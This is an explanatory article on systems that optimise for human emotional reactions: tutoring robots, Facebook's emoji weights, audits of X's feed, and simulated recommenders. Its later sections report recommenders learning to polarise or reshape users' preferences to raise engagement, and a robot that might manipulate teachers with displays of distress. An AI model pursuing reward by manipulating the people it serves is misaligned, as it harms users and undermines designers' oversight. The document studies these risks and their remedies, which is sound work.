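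A designer whose robots teach hundreds of children cannot read every child's table. A *policy summary* picks out a few situations, usually those where the choice of action matters most, and shows what the robot does in them. It would include a situation where the best response to a wrong answer is worth 40 points more than the worst, and leave out one where all seven responses are within a point of each other. The method could easily mislead on these robots, because a large gap may come from a single odd reaction, or from starting values that never changed, as in Tega's rows for negative valence. The summary also omits most situations, and a harmful habit may be in one of them.

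A *counterfactual* explanation describes what would have happened if the person had reacted differently. The designer can find out exactly what Tega would have done next if the child had frowned by looking up the row for a frown. It is harder to work out how Tega would behave today if the child had frowned last week. Gordon and colleagues logged all their data, so someone could change one reaction in the log and run the learning again. But at some point the altered robot would choose an action that the real one did not, and the log contains no reaction to that action. From then on, the explanation would depend on guesses about how the child would have reacted.

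### Robots that show how their learning is going

These four methods are for designers. A parent or teacher standing next to the robot needs something quicker, and Broekens and Chetouani (2021), in *Towards Transparent Robot Learning through TDRL-based Emotional Expressions*, argue that the robot should express simulated emotions derived from its own learning. They use the quantity in square brackets in Tega's learning rule:

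TD = r + γ·Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The robot's emotional display is based on the *temporal-difference error*, which is the reward plus the estimated value of what comes next, minus the value the robot expected. A positive error is joy and a negative one is distress. Hope and fear are the positive and negative errors that the robot predicts for the future. Suppose a robot expects 0.2 from an action that ends the task, and receives 1. The error is 0.8, so it shows joy. Once it has learned to expect 1, the same success produces no error and no joy, because the display tracks learning rather than success.

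In *The Role of Simulated Emotions in Reinforcement Learning*, Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens (2023) tested this with 61 adults, who taught a humanoid robot three colours. The robot asked which colour its eyes should be, tried one, and asked whether it was right. For 20 people the robot showed no emotion. For another 20 it used poses and phrases to express joy when the error went above 0.2, distress when it went below −0.2, and hope or fear when it predicted such an error. For the remaining 21 it also named the colour that the hope or fear was about.

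The displays made almost no difference. The robots learned equally fast, and people chose colours in much the same way. The only significant result after correction for multiple comparisons was that people rated the emotional robot as more novel than the plain one, 3.7 compared with 3.2 out of 5. Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens conclude that such displays neither help nor hurt on simple tasks. That is a little too strong, because a study with groups of 20 can reliably detect only large effects. Their explanation is convincing, though. Anyone could follow the robot's progress without help, and a teacher who saw that it was afraid of green still had to teach it green. The teacher also made all the important choices, so there was never a reason to step in. The two researchers recommend that future tests use complex tasks, robots with some autonomy, and emotions that show the teacher how to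 influence what the robot does.

Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Grounding Insight*, began with a specific misunderstanding. In an existing collection of 816 statements by people watching learning agents, observers often thought that an agent that was exploring or failing was not learning at all. The paper sets five design criteria for an artificial emotion meant to explain learning:

- *Relevance*: it should correct a misunderstanding that teachers have been shown to have.
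- *Interpretability*: it should correspond to an idea that people grasp intuitively.
- *Faithfulness*: it should reflect a real quantity in the learning process.
- *Scalability*: it should work over short and long stretches of time.
- *Generalisability*: it should use standard parts of reinforcement learning, so that it suits many systems.

Their signal, "Insight", is meant to resemble an "Aha!" moment. It is the average size of the last N errors, ignoring whether they were positive or negative:

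Insight = (|TD₁| + |TD₂| + … + |TD_N|) / N

Hilpert and colleagues tested it with N = 5 on a simulated cleaning robot that earned points for removing dirt and reaching an exit and lost points for breaking vases. Insight peaked during the first 2,400 steps, before the robot's rewards had visibly increased, and mostly faded as its behaviour settled. Those early peaks would have given a teacher reason to be patient, but the test involved no human teachers, so whether people would understand the signal remains unknown.

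The simulated rewards were also fixed, whereas people's reactions vary. Suppose a child smiles half the time whatever the robot does, and a smile is worth 1. The best estimate is 0.5, and every outcome differs from it by 0.5. With γ = 0, Insight would stay at 0.5 indefinitely, and the robot would keep displaying discoveries after it had nothing left to discover. A designer who added Insight to Tega or the comedian would first have to separate learning from noise, the same problem that made their policies hard to interpret.

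### Does the display change the feedback?

A display that explains the robot to its teacher may also influence the teacher. Broekens and Chetouani note that people's feedback depends on what the robot is currently doing, and that a robot's actions affect how people teach. If a robot looks distressed after a low score, a kind teacher may score the next attempt more generously. The robot's reward would then partly measure sympathy, and it could learn actions that lead it to look distressed. This could happen even though a fixed formula, not the policy, determines the expression.

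The colour experiment offers some evidence against this. People's answers about whether the robot had picked the right colour always matched the truth, even when it acted distressed. However, being lenient would have meant saying that a wrong colour was right, and people have much more room to be kind when they rate a joke or a story. The experimenters had also fixed the reward in advance, so a generous answer could not have affected what the robot learned.

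Gordon and colleagues, however, found that children's facial valence dropped sharply after the Tega robot's sad behaviour, when they compared the ten seconds before and after each of its gestures. Valence was part of Tega's reward, so an emotional display did change the feedback. If such a robot automatically looked sad after every disappointing result, the child's face might fall, which would lower the next reward and make the robot look sad again.

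Hilpert and colleagues acknowledge the risk that a robot could manipulate teachers into giving more feedback by imitating distress or satisfaction. They rely on the relevance criterion to keep such signals focused on teaching, and on the faithfulness criterion to prevent people from trusting the robot too much. Neither criterion rules out sympathy, since a display of distress can be accurate and still make a teacher more generous. The display is also meant to have some influence, by leading teachers to wait, step in or try something else. This influence becomes a problem when the expression that follows a behaviour changes the score the behaviour receives. Researchers could test for this by showing people identical recordings of a robot at work, including the emotional display for only half of them, and comparing their scores.

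## Facebook's emoji weights and outside tests of feed ranking

Tega learned from one child at a time, and its designers could read its whole policy. A social network's feed learns from the reactions of millions of people and uses them to rank posts that other people wrote. From 2017, Facebook's ranking formula gave extra weight to emoji that express emotion. Internal documents describe what the company's staff later learned about its effects, and outside researchers have developed ways to test feeds without such documents.

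### A weighted sum of predicted reactions

A platform has far more new posts than any user can read. As *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* explains, its software removes clearly illegal posts, selects candidates for each user and ranks them in a timeline. The company wants to keep users entertained so that they see more advertisements, but that goal is too vague to determine which of two posts should come first, so engineers use predicted reactions as a proxy.

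For every candidate post, trained models estimate how likely this user is to react in each possible way, and a formula adds up the estimates:

score = w₁·p₁ + w₂·p₂ + … + wₙ·pₙ

Each p is the estimated probability of one kind of reaction, such as a like, a comment or an angry emoji, and each w is the number of points that reaction is worth. The models learn the probabilities from past behaviour, but employees choose the weights.

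Suppose a user has a 10 percent chance of liking post A and a 1 percent chance of giving it an angry reaction. For post B, both chances are 4 percent. If a like is worth 1 point and an angry reaction 5, the scores are:

A: 0.10 × 1 + 0.01 × 5 = 0.15

B: 0.04 × 1 + 0.04 × 5 = 0.24

Post B ranks first, although the user is more likely to react to post A. If an angry reaction is worth nothing, A ranks first, with a score of 0.10 to B's 0.04. The two posts tie when an angry reaction is worth 2 points.

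Such a feed is an affect-optimising system because its models learn from the reactions that its top-ranked posts provoke. The formula scores each post only by the immediate reactions it is expected to provoke. A recommender that plans further ahead can also increase its reward by changing what its users want.

### Five likes for an emoji

In October 2021, the Washington Post published the history of Facebook's emoji weights in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), which drew on internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had disclosed. The US Securities and Exchange Commission had received the documents, in which at least one employee's name was blacked out (Nieman Lab, 2021).

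Facebook added five emoji to the like button in 2016: "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry". In 2017, users were posting and talking to each other less, and the company, trying to reverse the decline, made each new reaction worth five likes. Staff reasoned that an emoji showed a stronger impression than a like because choosing one takes an extra step. Facebook also tended to give high weights to new features it wanted people to adopt. In public, it said it was weighting the reactions only "a little more than likes".

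The weight of the angry reaction fell in three steps. Applied to posts A and B, the successive weights give these scores:

| Period | "Angry" | "Love" and "sad" | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| From 2018 | 4 | 4 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 2020, before September | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.115 | 0.10 |
| From September 2020 | 0 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

The order of these two posts would not have changed until the second cut, about three years after Facebook introduced the weights.

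Early on, one employee warned that favouring "controversial" posts could inadvertently let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague replied, "It's possible." In 2019, the company's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on posts containing political misinformation, toxic remarks, low-quality news or false claims about health. Researchers concluded the same year that political figures were "weaponizing" the angry reaction.

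In April 2019, Facebook introduced a mechanism to demote posts that drew disproportionately many angry reactions, but the documents do not show how widely the company used it. From July, employees proposed reducing the weights of several emoji. A later version kept "love" and "sad" weighted at four likes each, because staff considered them safer. At the last minute, the company dropped the plan to extend these measures worldwide. An employee later wrote that "the voice of caution" had won by not distinguishing between emotions.

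The caution about giving anger a lower weight had some basis. One employee called anger a "core human emotion", and another pointed out that protest movements against corrupt governments might depend on posts that make people angry. Lowering the weight meant deciding that some feelings should count for less than others. But equal weights were not neutral either, since the company had chosen to treat an angry reaction to a post as a reason to show people more posts like it.

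In 2020, further research showed that users consistently disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts. Facebook then cut the weight of every emoji reaction to 1.5 likes, and in September it cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, while their activity on the site stayed the same.

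Merrill and Oremus give no figures for these declines, and the zero weight may not be the only cause. In the same round of changes, Facebook raised the weights of "love" and "sad" to two likes and stopped counting one-character comments, which people had used to push posts up the feed because each comment was worth 15 likes. Still, Facebook had adopted the emoji weights to keep users engaged, so if activity did not fall when angry reactions stopped counting, the company had been tolerating the harm for little or no gain.

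Facebook's spokesperson, Dani Lever, told the Post the company was still working to understand which content creates negative experiences, including posts with a disproportionate share of angry reactions, so that it could show that content to fewer people. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that the company had a team to track them down.

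### Did anger matter much?

Some commentators thought the Post had exaggerated the role of anger. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that the Post's headline mentioned only anger, although the extra weight had applied to all five new emoji. Reason (2021) pointed out that people used "love" about 25 times as often as "angry".

A 2020 document lists 63 billion likes, 11 billion "love" reactions and 429 million "angry" reactions a week. With each emoji worth four likes, anger would have supplied about 1.6 percent of the points from those three reactions. Facebook was therefore mainly rewarding posts that people liked or loved.

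However, a feed ranks posts against each other, so a reaction that is rare overall can still decide which post comes first. In the original calculation, post B gets 0.20 of its 0.24 points from anger. Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were concentrated on the kinds of post the company was trying to suppress. Anger could therefore have had a large effect on what people saw about politics and health, even with a small share of the total.

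### What the formula could not show

Unlike the parameters of a neural network, Facebook's weights had plain meanings. An employee in 2017 could have worked out the example of posts A and B. The employee who warned of clickbait foresaw part of the problem, but the company took two years to confirm it because the effects depended on facts not in the formula.

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, once told a user in a public comment that people could use the angry reaction to show they disliked something. Facebook's ranking formula treated the same click as a request for similar posts, so a user who followed his suggestion would have seen more of what they disliked.

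Authors also adapt to how a feed ranks posts. The Wall Street Journal (2021) reported that Facebook's researchers had found publishers and political parties shifting their posts towards outrage and sensationalism, because this brought comments and reactions. The ranking change it described also gave heavy weight to comments and reshared posts, so the emoji weights were only part of the cause. If an author rewrites post A so that the chance of an angry reaction rises from 1 to 4 percent and the chance of a like falls from 10 to 6 percent, its score under the 2017 weights rises from 0.15 to 0.26. Authors can learn that such changes help without knowing the weights, because they can see which of their posts reach more people.

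The formula also made Facebook's safeguards less effective. When the software classified a post as harmful, it could halve the post's score. The average post scored a few hundred, so halving usually pushed a post far down the feed. In 2019, a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few had reached a billion, so a harmful post could have its score halved and still appear at the top.

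For these reasons, nobody could assess the formula just by reading it. Facebook's staff had to measure which posts it promoted, and could do so because they had the company's data.

### Comparing a feed with a baseline

Outside researchers can audit a feed's behaviour, usually by comparing it with a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from accounts the person follows. These audits are still needed when the source code is available. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) recounts that Twitter, now called X, published its ranking algorithm in March 2023 and that researchers have continued to audit the feed since. In one of these audits, Bouchaud and colleagues (2023) found that the feed favoured emotionally charged and toxic posts.

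That finding alone does not show that the feed works against its users' wishes, because they may prefer emotional posts. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) therefore asked users what they wanted to see. They recruited 806 Twitter users through a crowd-working site in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown each person, while covering the page so the person could not read them in advance. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then read both sets in random order and said, for each tweet, what emotions the author expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

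The researchers report differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much the chronological tweets usually vary. By convention, 0.2 SD is a small effect and 0.5 SD is a medium one. Authors in the ranked feed expressed 0.47 SD more anger and 0.24 SD more hostility to the reader's political opponents. Readers felt 0.27 SD angrier, and their view of their opponents worsened by 0.17 SD. For political tweets alone, the differences were 0.75 SD for anger expressed and 0.37 SD for anger felt.

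Readers reported more happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety with the ranked tweets. Milli and colleagues had predicted that they would feel happier and less angry, because platforms test their algorithms for whether users come back. Readers wanted tweets from the ranked feed slightly more overall, by 0.06 SD, but wanted its political tweets less, by 0.18 SD. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed. For politics, then, the algorithm was better at holding people's attention than at showing them what they said they wanted.

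The researchers also simulated a feed based on stated wishes, using the ten tweets each person rated highest out of roughly twenty. This feed had less anger and more happiness, but fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Ranking by stated wishes may therefore make a feed less angry but more one-sided. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the other side, they greatly reduced that hostility without making the feed more one-sided. The simulation is a rough guide to what a platform could achieve, since it had so few tweets to choose from.

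The audit has other limits. Its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they had to consider every tweet, whereas people usually scroll past some. A chronological feed is also an imperfect baseline. People often find the accounts they follow through the algorithm, so the chronological feed already reflects some of the algorithm's influence, and the comparison may understate that influence. The researchers also tested the feed for less than three weeks. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) suggests that timing can matter. It simulated a switch to a chronological feed and found that the switch reduced retweeting on average but increased it in about a third of the months.

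### When a reply means disagreement

*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, August 2026) found a pattern on X that resembles the problem with Facebook's angry emoji. In this audit, the researchers asked 715 American users in the autumn of 2024 how important 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, were to them. They used a language model to label the values expressed in posts from the accounts these people followed, then checked which of those posts X had promoted into the ranked feed.

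They compared the order of each person's values with the order in the posts, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). The average correlation was 0.30 between people's own values and those in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 between their own values and those the algorithm promoted. The mismatch with the algorithm was larger for Democrats, at −0.23, than for Republicans, at −0.04. In a second study, the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

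Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are partly responsible. People mostly liked and reposted content that matched their values, but the posts they replied to matched much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. X's formula gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so a user who argues with posts may see more that they disagree with.

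The evidence for this explanation is thin. It rests on 961 reactions from 149 people, and only 6.8 percent of those reactions, or about 65, were replies. The researchers also acknowledge that the study did not test whether replying caused the mismatch. The overall negative correlation is better supported, at least for Democrats, because it appeared in both studies.

### Changing the feed

These audits measure what an algorithm selects, but researchers have to change the selection to find out how it affects people. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this in the summer of 2024 without X's cooperation (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024). Their browser extension intercepted each participant's feed and sent it to a server, where a language model scored every political post from 0 to 8 for signs of hostility, such as support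 for political violence or opposition to working with the other party. Posts that scored at least 4 counted as hostile. The server returned the feed in a new order about three seconds later.

Two ten-day experiments on X left participants' feeds unchanged for the first three days. For the next week, one experiment moved hostile posts down the feeds of some of its 727 participants, and the other added more hostile posts to the feeds of some of its 529. The remaining participants in both experiments kept X's own order. Moving hostile posts down reduced exposure to them by 91 percent, and adding more increased it by 23 percent.

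Afterwards, participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who had seen fewer hostile posts gave ratings 2.11 points higher than their control group, and those who had seen more gave ratings 2.48 points lower. Piccardi and colleagues equate these shifts with at least three years of the rise in *affective polarisation*, which is hostility towards the other party. The estimates are imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate.

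Short surveys inside the feed measured emotions on a 100-point scale. Anger fell by 5.1 points and sadness by 3.7 when people saw fewer hostile posts, and both rose by similar amounts when people saw more. Calm and excitement did not change. The survey the day after the experiment found no effect on emotions, so the changes were probably brief. Three quarters of the participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they were giving answers they thought the researchers wanted.

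This is stronger evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of feeds, because the experiment assigned feeds at random. But everyone in it identified with one of the two main parties, used X on a computer and had a feed that was at least 5 percent political. The experiment also does not show that X's algorithm favours hostile posts. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones.

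Accounts of the effect on X's business differ. The 2024 preprint found no significant change in engagement. *Science* published a later version in 2025. According to ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart*, that version found that people whose feeds had less hostility spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts, although they reacted to a slightly larger share of the posts they saw. The Decoder also reported less time and fewer likes. If these reports are right, X would have a commercial reason not to rank hostile posts lower, unlike Facebook, whose users stayed just as active after the angry reaction's weight was cut to zero.

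### Experiments that found no effect

The best-known evidence against a political effect comes from experiments that researchers ran with Meta on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) lists four changes they tested: fewer reshared posts, less content from like-minded sources, no political advertisements, and a chronological feed. None of them affected polarisation.

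The changes did alter what people saw. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, showing people fewer posts from like-minded sources also reduced the amount of uncivil language and the number of posts from repeat spreaders of misinformation that they saw. Guess and colleagues (2023) still found no significant effect of a chronological feed on affective polarisation up to three months after the change. These experiments lasted much longer than Piccardi's, and a brief change of feeling on X may fade.

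The two sets of results can also both be correct. A chronological feed changes many things at once, some of which may cancel each other out, whereas Piccardi and colleagues moved only hostile posts. The studies also covered different platforms and years. Beckwith quotes Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes* as saying that what is true of Facebook might not be true of TikTok.

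Turning an algorithm off may not undo the effects it has already had. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested switching the algorithm on and off over seven weeks in 2023. The experiment involved 4,965 active users, according to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*. People who switched from a chronological feed to X's algorithm became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. People who switched the other way did not change back.

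The University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, attributes the difference to accounts that people started following because of the algorithm. They kept following these accounts after it was turned off, so their chronological feeds still reflected its influence. An experiment that only turns an algorithm off, as the one on Meta's platforms did, would miss this kind of effect. This does not fully explain the conflict with Piccardi's results, however, because neither turning the algorithm on nor turning it off changed affective polarisation (feelings towards the other party), although the algorithm did change opinions on current issues.

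### Six months on three platforms

Stray and colleagues ran a longer test with a similar browser extension. From September 2024 to February 2025, 9,386 people used Facebook, Reddit and X with either the usual feeds or one of five alternatives. Two alternatives moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and one of them also moved down insults and moral outrage. The other three each added news from reliable sources, posts that challenged political stereotypes, or posts likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats.

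Taken together, the alternatives reduced the index of affective polarisation by 0.027 SD, which included a fall of about 1.5 points in the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one. Three of the ten outcomes that Stray and colleagues had planned in advance to test changed significantly. One significant result in ten could easily occur by chance, but three are less likely to, and the fall in polarisation agrees with Piccardi's finding. The fall is still very small, and only 3,739 people answered the final survey.

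Average use fell by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, and rose by 19 seconds on X. Changes this small would give a platform little commercial reason to reject the alternatives. But participants, though a little less hostile, reported slightly worse experiences, and the researchers found no improvement in their well-being.

Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, partly because authors would then have a reason to write differently. Their experiment could not test this because it altered the feeds of only a few thousand people. That is too few for a publisher to notice, so the posts available for those feeds were still written for the platforms' usual algorithms.

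## Simulated recommenders that change what users want

Unlike Facebook's formula, some recommenders learn to maximise engagement over a longer period. They may get more engagement overall by showing a post that gets little today but makes the user react more strongly tomorrow. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) describe long-term optimisation as a growing trend. Nobody can directly observe whether a real user's preferences have changed, so the main experiments use simulated users, whose preferences the researchers can look up.

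### The influence incentive

Suppose a calm user gives a reward of 0.5 for a neutral item and stays calm. An outrage item yields only 0.3 but leaves the user agitated, and an agitated user gives 0.9 for every further outrage item. A system that maximises reward over one step shows the neutral item, but one that maximises it over two steps shows outrage items, because they yield 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2, while two neutral items yield 1.0. Over ten steps, outrage items yield 8.4 and neutral items yield 5.0.

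To describe this in general, the expected total reward has to include the user's state:

J(π) = E[ r(u₁, a₁) + r(u₂, a₂) + … + r(u_T, a_T) ]

Here u₁ is the user's state at the first step and a₁ is the system's action, which helps determine the next state, u₂. Let J* be the highest total any policy can reach, and J₀ the highest total a policy can reach while leaving the user's states as they would have been without the system. The influence incentive is J* − J₀. In the example it is 0 over one step, 0.2 over two steps and 3.4 over ten.

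*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines simple cases in which the user has two possible states and cannot return to the first after leaving it. It proves that if the average reward per step is higher in the second state, a system that maximises reward as it arrives will always move the user there, provided it adds up reward over enough steps.

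The system needs no concept of agitation to do this. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) points out that recommenders usually record recent clicks and do not try to estimate the opinions behind them. Those clicks are enough for a learning procedure to discover that some sequences of posts lead to more clicks than others.

### Selecting for predictable users

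A system that tries to predict clicks can improve by making better predictions or by changing its users until they are easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when a learning procedure starts to change users in this way. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's input data that the system itself causes.

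The researchers simulated a news service with several types of user. Each type had a level of interest in each kind of article and a level of loyalty, which determined how often its members visited. Seeing an article always increased users' interest in its topic, and their loyalty rose or fell with how much the article interested them. A small neural network learned to predict their clicks. In some runs the researchers added *population-based training*, which runs 20 recommenders side by side and, every ten steps, overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best.

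Each network learned only from its current predictions, so its training didn't reward it for changing users in ways that would make later predictions easier. Selection did reward this, because recommenders whose users had become more predictable scored better and survived. With selection, accuracy improved faster, users' interests moved faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user remained.

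Krueger and colleagues built these shifts into the simulation, so the shifts alone prove nothing about real users. The simulation is still informative because the training method affected how large the shifts were. Among recommenders with more than 60 percent accuracy, those trained with selection changed users more than equally accurate ones trained without it. An engineer who added this kind of selection to speed up training could therefore change how the system affects its users without noticing.

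### Moving tastes to one spot

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues asked whether a company could predict such shifts before releasing a recommender. They represented each simulated user's taste as an angle on a circle and started everyone near 130 degrees. Users adjusted their tastes towards what they expected the feed to offer, a rule based on a theory from economics. The researchers also made users with tastes near 80 or 270 degrees choose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement from them.

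A recommender that used reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement moved users' tastes far from where they started and concentrated them in one region. A recommender that maximised only the next reaction did the same to a lesser degree. These changes in what users want, caused by the recommender, are called *induced preference shifts*. When users saw random items, their tastes stayed more spread out and drifted in the opposite direction.

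The researchers then trained a neural network on 7,500 recorded sequences of ten interactions. They gave it only what each user had been offered and had chosen, the same data a real company would have, and it estimated the user's tastes and how they would change next. It predicted quite well how tastes would drift when users were shown random items, although its training data came from other recommenders.

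### Polarising users to get more clicks

Kasirzadeh and Evans call it *user tampering* when a recommender manipulates users' opinions to increase long-term engagement. In their simulation, a recommender showed each user 30 political posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. A "strong left" user, for example, began with a 40 percent chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10 percent chance of clicking on a post from either of the other sources. Seeing a post from the opposing side raised users' chance of clicking on posts from their own side, up to 75 percent. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on field research that found exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

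The recommender learned with a table of values, much like the Tega robot's. For left-wing users, it learned a three-phase policy. In roughly the first quarter of the posts, it tried centrist and left-wing items to identify the user. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing posts, which these users rarely clicked on. In the second half it showed left-wing posts, which the users were now much keener on. It did the reverse for right-wing users, and it used the same strategy on users it had not been trained on. Centrist users, whom it could not polarise in the simulation, mostly got centrist posts.

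Kasirzadeh and Evans compared this policy with a crude alternative that showed random posts for the first ten steps and then kept to whichever source had done best. The alternative received about as much reward. They find this more concerning, because training repeatedly produced the polarising policy even though a safer one was available. The result also suggests that a platform would lose little by giving up the polarising policy. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the alternative's random phase shows a left-wing user about three right-wing posts, which also polarises that user a little.

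Their formal definition suggests a more direct test. A recommender exploits user tampering if the same training would have produced a different policy in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences. Anyone with a simulator can remove that effect, retrain the recommender and compare the two policies, but nobody can remove the effect on a live platform.

### What real data could confirm

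In all three simulations the researchers wrote the rule by which users change, and in two they deliberately made some users or tastes more rewarding than others. The simulations show that ordinary training methods can find and use an incentive to influence users when there is one, but not how large that incentive is on any real platform. In 2022 Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

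Companies could assign content at random to find out whether a month of outrage makes people click on more outrage afterwards. They could also check whether a model like the one Carroll and colleagues trained predicts the choices of users it has not seen. In the simulation, errors in predicted choices were a good sign that the researchers had assumed the wrong rule for how people choose. But accurate predictions would not establish what users want, because someone who clicks on more outrage may have come to prefer it or may have become easier to provoke.

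A platform could also search its logs for the pattern Kasirzadeh and Evans found, in which posts expected to get poor reactions regularly come before posts expected to get very good ones. Ordinary exploration also produces unpopular recommendations, so the suspicious cases would be those in which the recommender kept making them after learning what the user liked.

### Counting fewer steps

The simplest remedy is to make the system optimise only for the next reaction. For the calm user in the example, this removes the incentive completely. It does not help a user who is already agitated, because outrage is then also the best choice for the next step. A single random outrage item shown during exploration would be enough to put a calm user in that state.

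Some kinds of influence also increase reward immediately. Suppose a clickbait headline gives a reward of 0.7 but leaves the user distrustful, so that every later item gives 0.2, while a neutral item gives 0.5. A system that counts only the next step prefers clickbait. Over ten steps, starting with clickbait gives a total of 2.5 and showing only neutral items gives 5.0, so here a longer horizon protects the user. According to Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. They conclude that shortening the horizon removes some forms of influence, makes others less worthwhile and hides the long-term downsides of others, so no length is safe in general.

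Short-sightedness is also hard to guarantee. Krueger and colleagues tested for it with a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next one by a point, so an agent that counts only the present reward should never cooperate. Agents trained with simple learning methods almost never did, but agents trained with selection among large populations often cooperated.

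Even without selection, a standard learning method with its discount factor set to zero kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs. This happened because an agent that usually cooperates has usually cooperated on the previous step too, so the high rewards from earlier cooperation arrive as it cooperates again, and the method credits them to the current action by mistake. A designer who checked only the discount factor would have believed that the agent ignored the future.

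The researchers' remedy was *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that any benefit from its influence goes to another learner. This worked well in the game but not in the simulated news service. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) repeated the news experiment in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They found that swapping slowed the change in users' interests at first but led to more change in the end, because it also made the recommenders more accurate.

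### Penalising departures from natural change

Carroll and colleagues' remedy in 2022 was to let the system plan ahead but reward it less for moving people. They judged each recommended item three times: by the user's current preferences, by the user's original preferences, and by the preferences the user would have had after seeing random items. They called the last of these "natural" preferences and trained a recommender on all three scores with equal weight. With full knowledge of how the simulated users changed, they obtained these results:

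| Recommender | Current preferences | Original preferences | "Natural" preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next reaction only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-term with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The last recommender trained on the total, so its high total is unsurprising. The drop in its score by current preferences, which corresponds to engagement, is more informative. That score fell by about 30 percent, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but few companies would describe a drop in engagement of that size that way.

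A real company would not fully know its users and would have to rely on a learned model of them. When the researchers used such a model, the penalised recommender still did far better, with a true total of 15.52 against 3.36 for the unpenalised one. The model ranked the two correctly but estimated the unpenalised one's total at 7.17, more than twice the true figure. Such a model could therefore help a company choose between two recommenders, but would be a poor guide to whether either was safe enough to release.

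The penalty also depends on the choice of baseline. A random feed is an odd stand-in for how preferences would change naturally, and people often have good reasons to change their minds, including what they learn from a feed. Carroll and colleagues accept that their list of safe changes is incomplete and that the method will penalise some harmless recommenders.

### Giving no credit for changing the user

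Farquhar and colleagues propose a *path-specific objective*, which gives an action no credit for reward it earns by changing a *delicate* part of the world, but still counts reward it earns in other ways. They call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. Users' preferences are an example.

To calculate it, the designer replaces the user's later states with the states that would have followed some default action. In the example, the default leaves the user calm. Ten outrage items then score 0.3 each, or 3.0 in total, while ten neutral items total 5.0. The system therefore shows neutral items, even though it plans ten steps ahead.

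Unlike a penalty, a path-specific objective gives the system no reason to keep preferences fixed. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but someone is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. With a path-specific objective, the agent takes the long way, because pushing earns no credit. If the person falls in for some other reason, including the agent's own random mistake, the agent takes the short way.

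The researchers consider this flexibility desirable in many cases. It also answers an objection from Kasirzadeh and Evans, who worry that a system with a frozen model of its users would ignore someone who developed an interest in politics independently. The flexibility is less desirable when a user becomes agitated by accident, because a system that takes the user's current state as given at each decision would show outrage-provoking content for as long as the agitation lasted.

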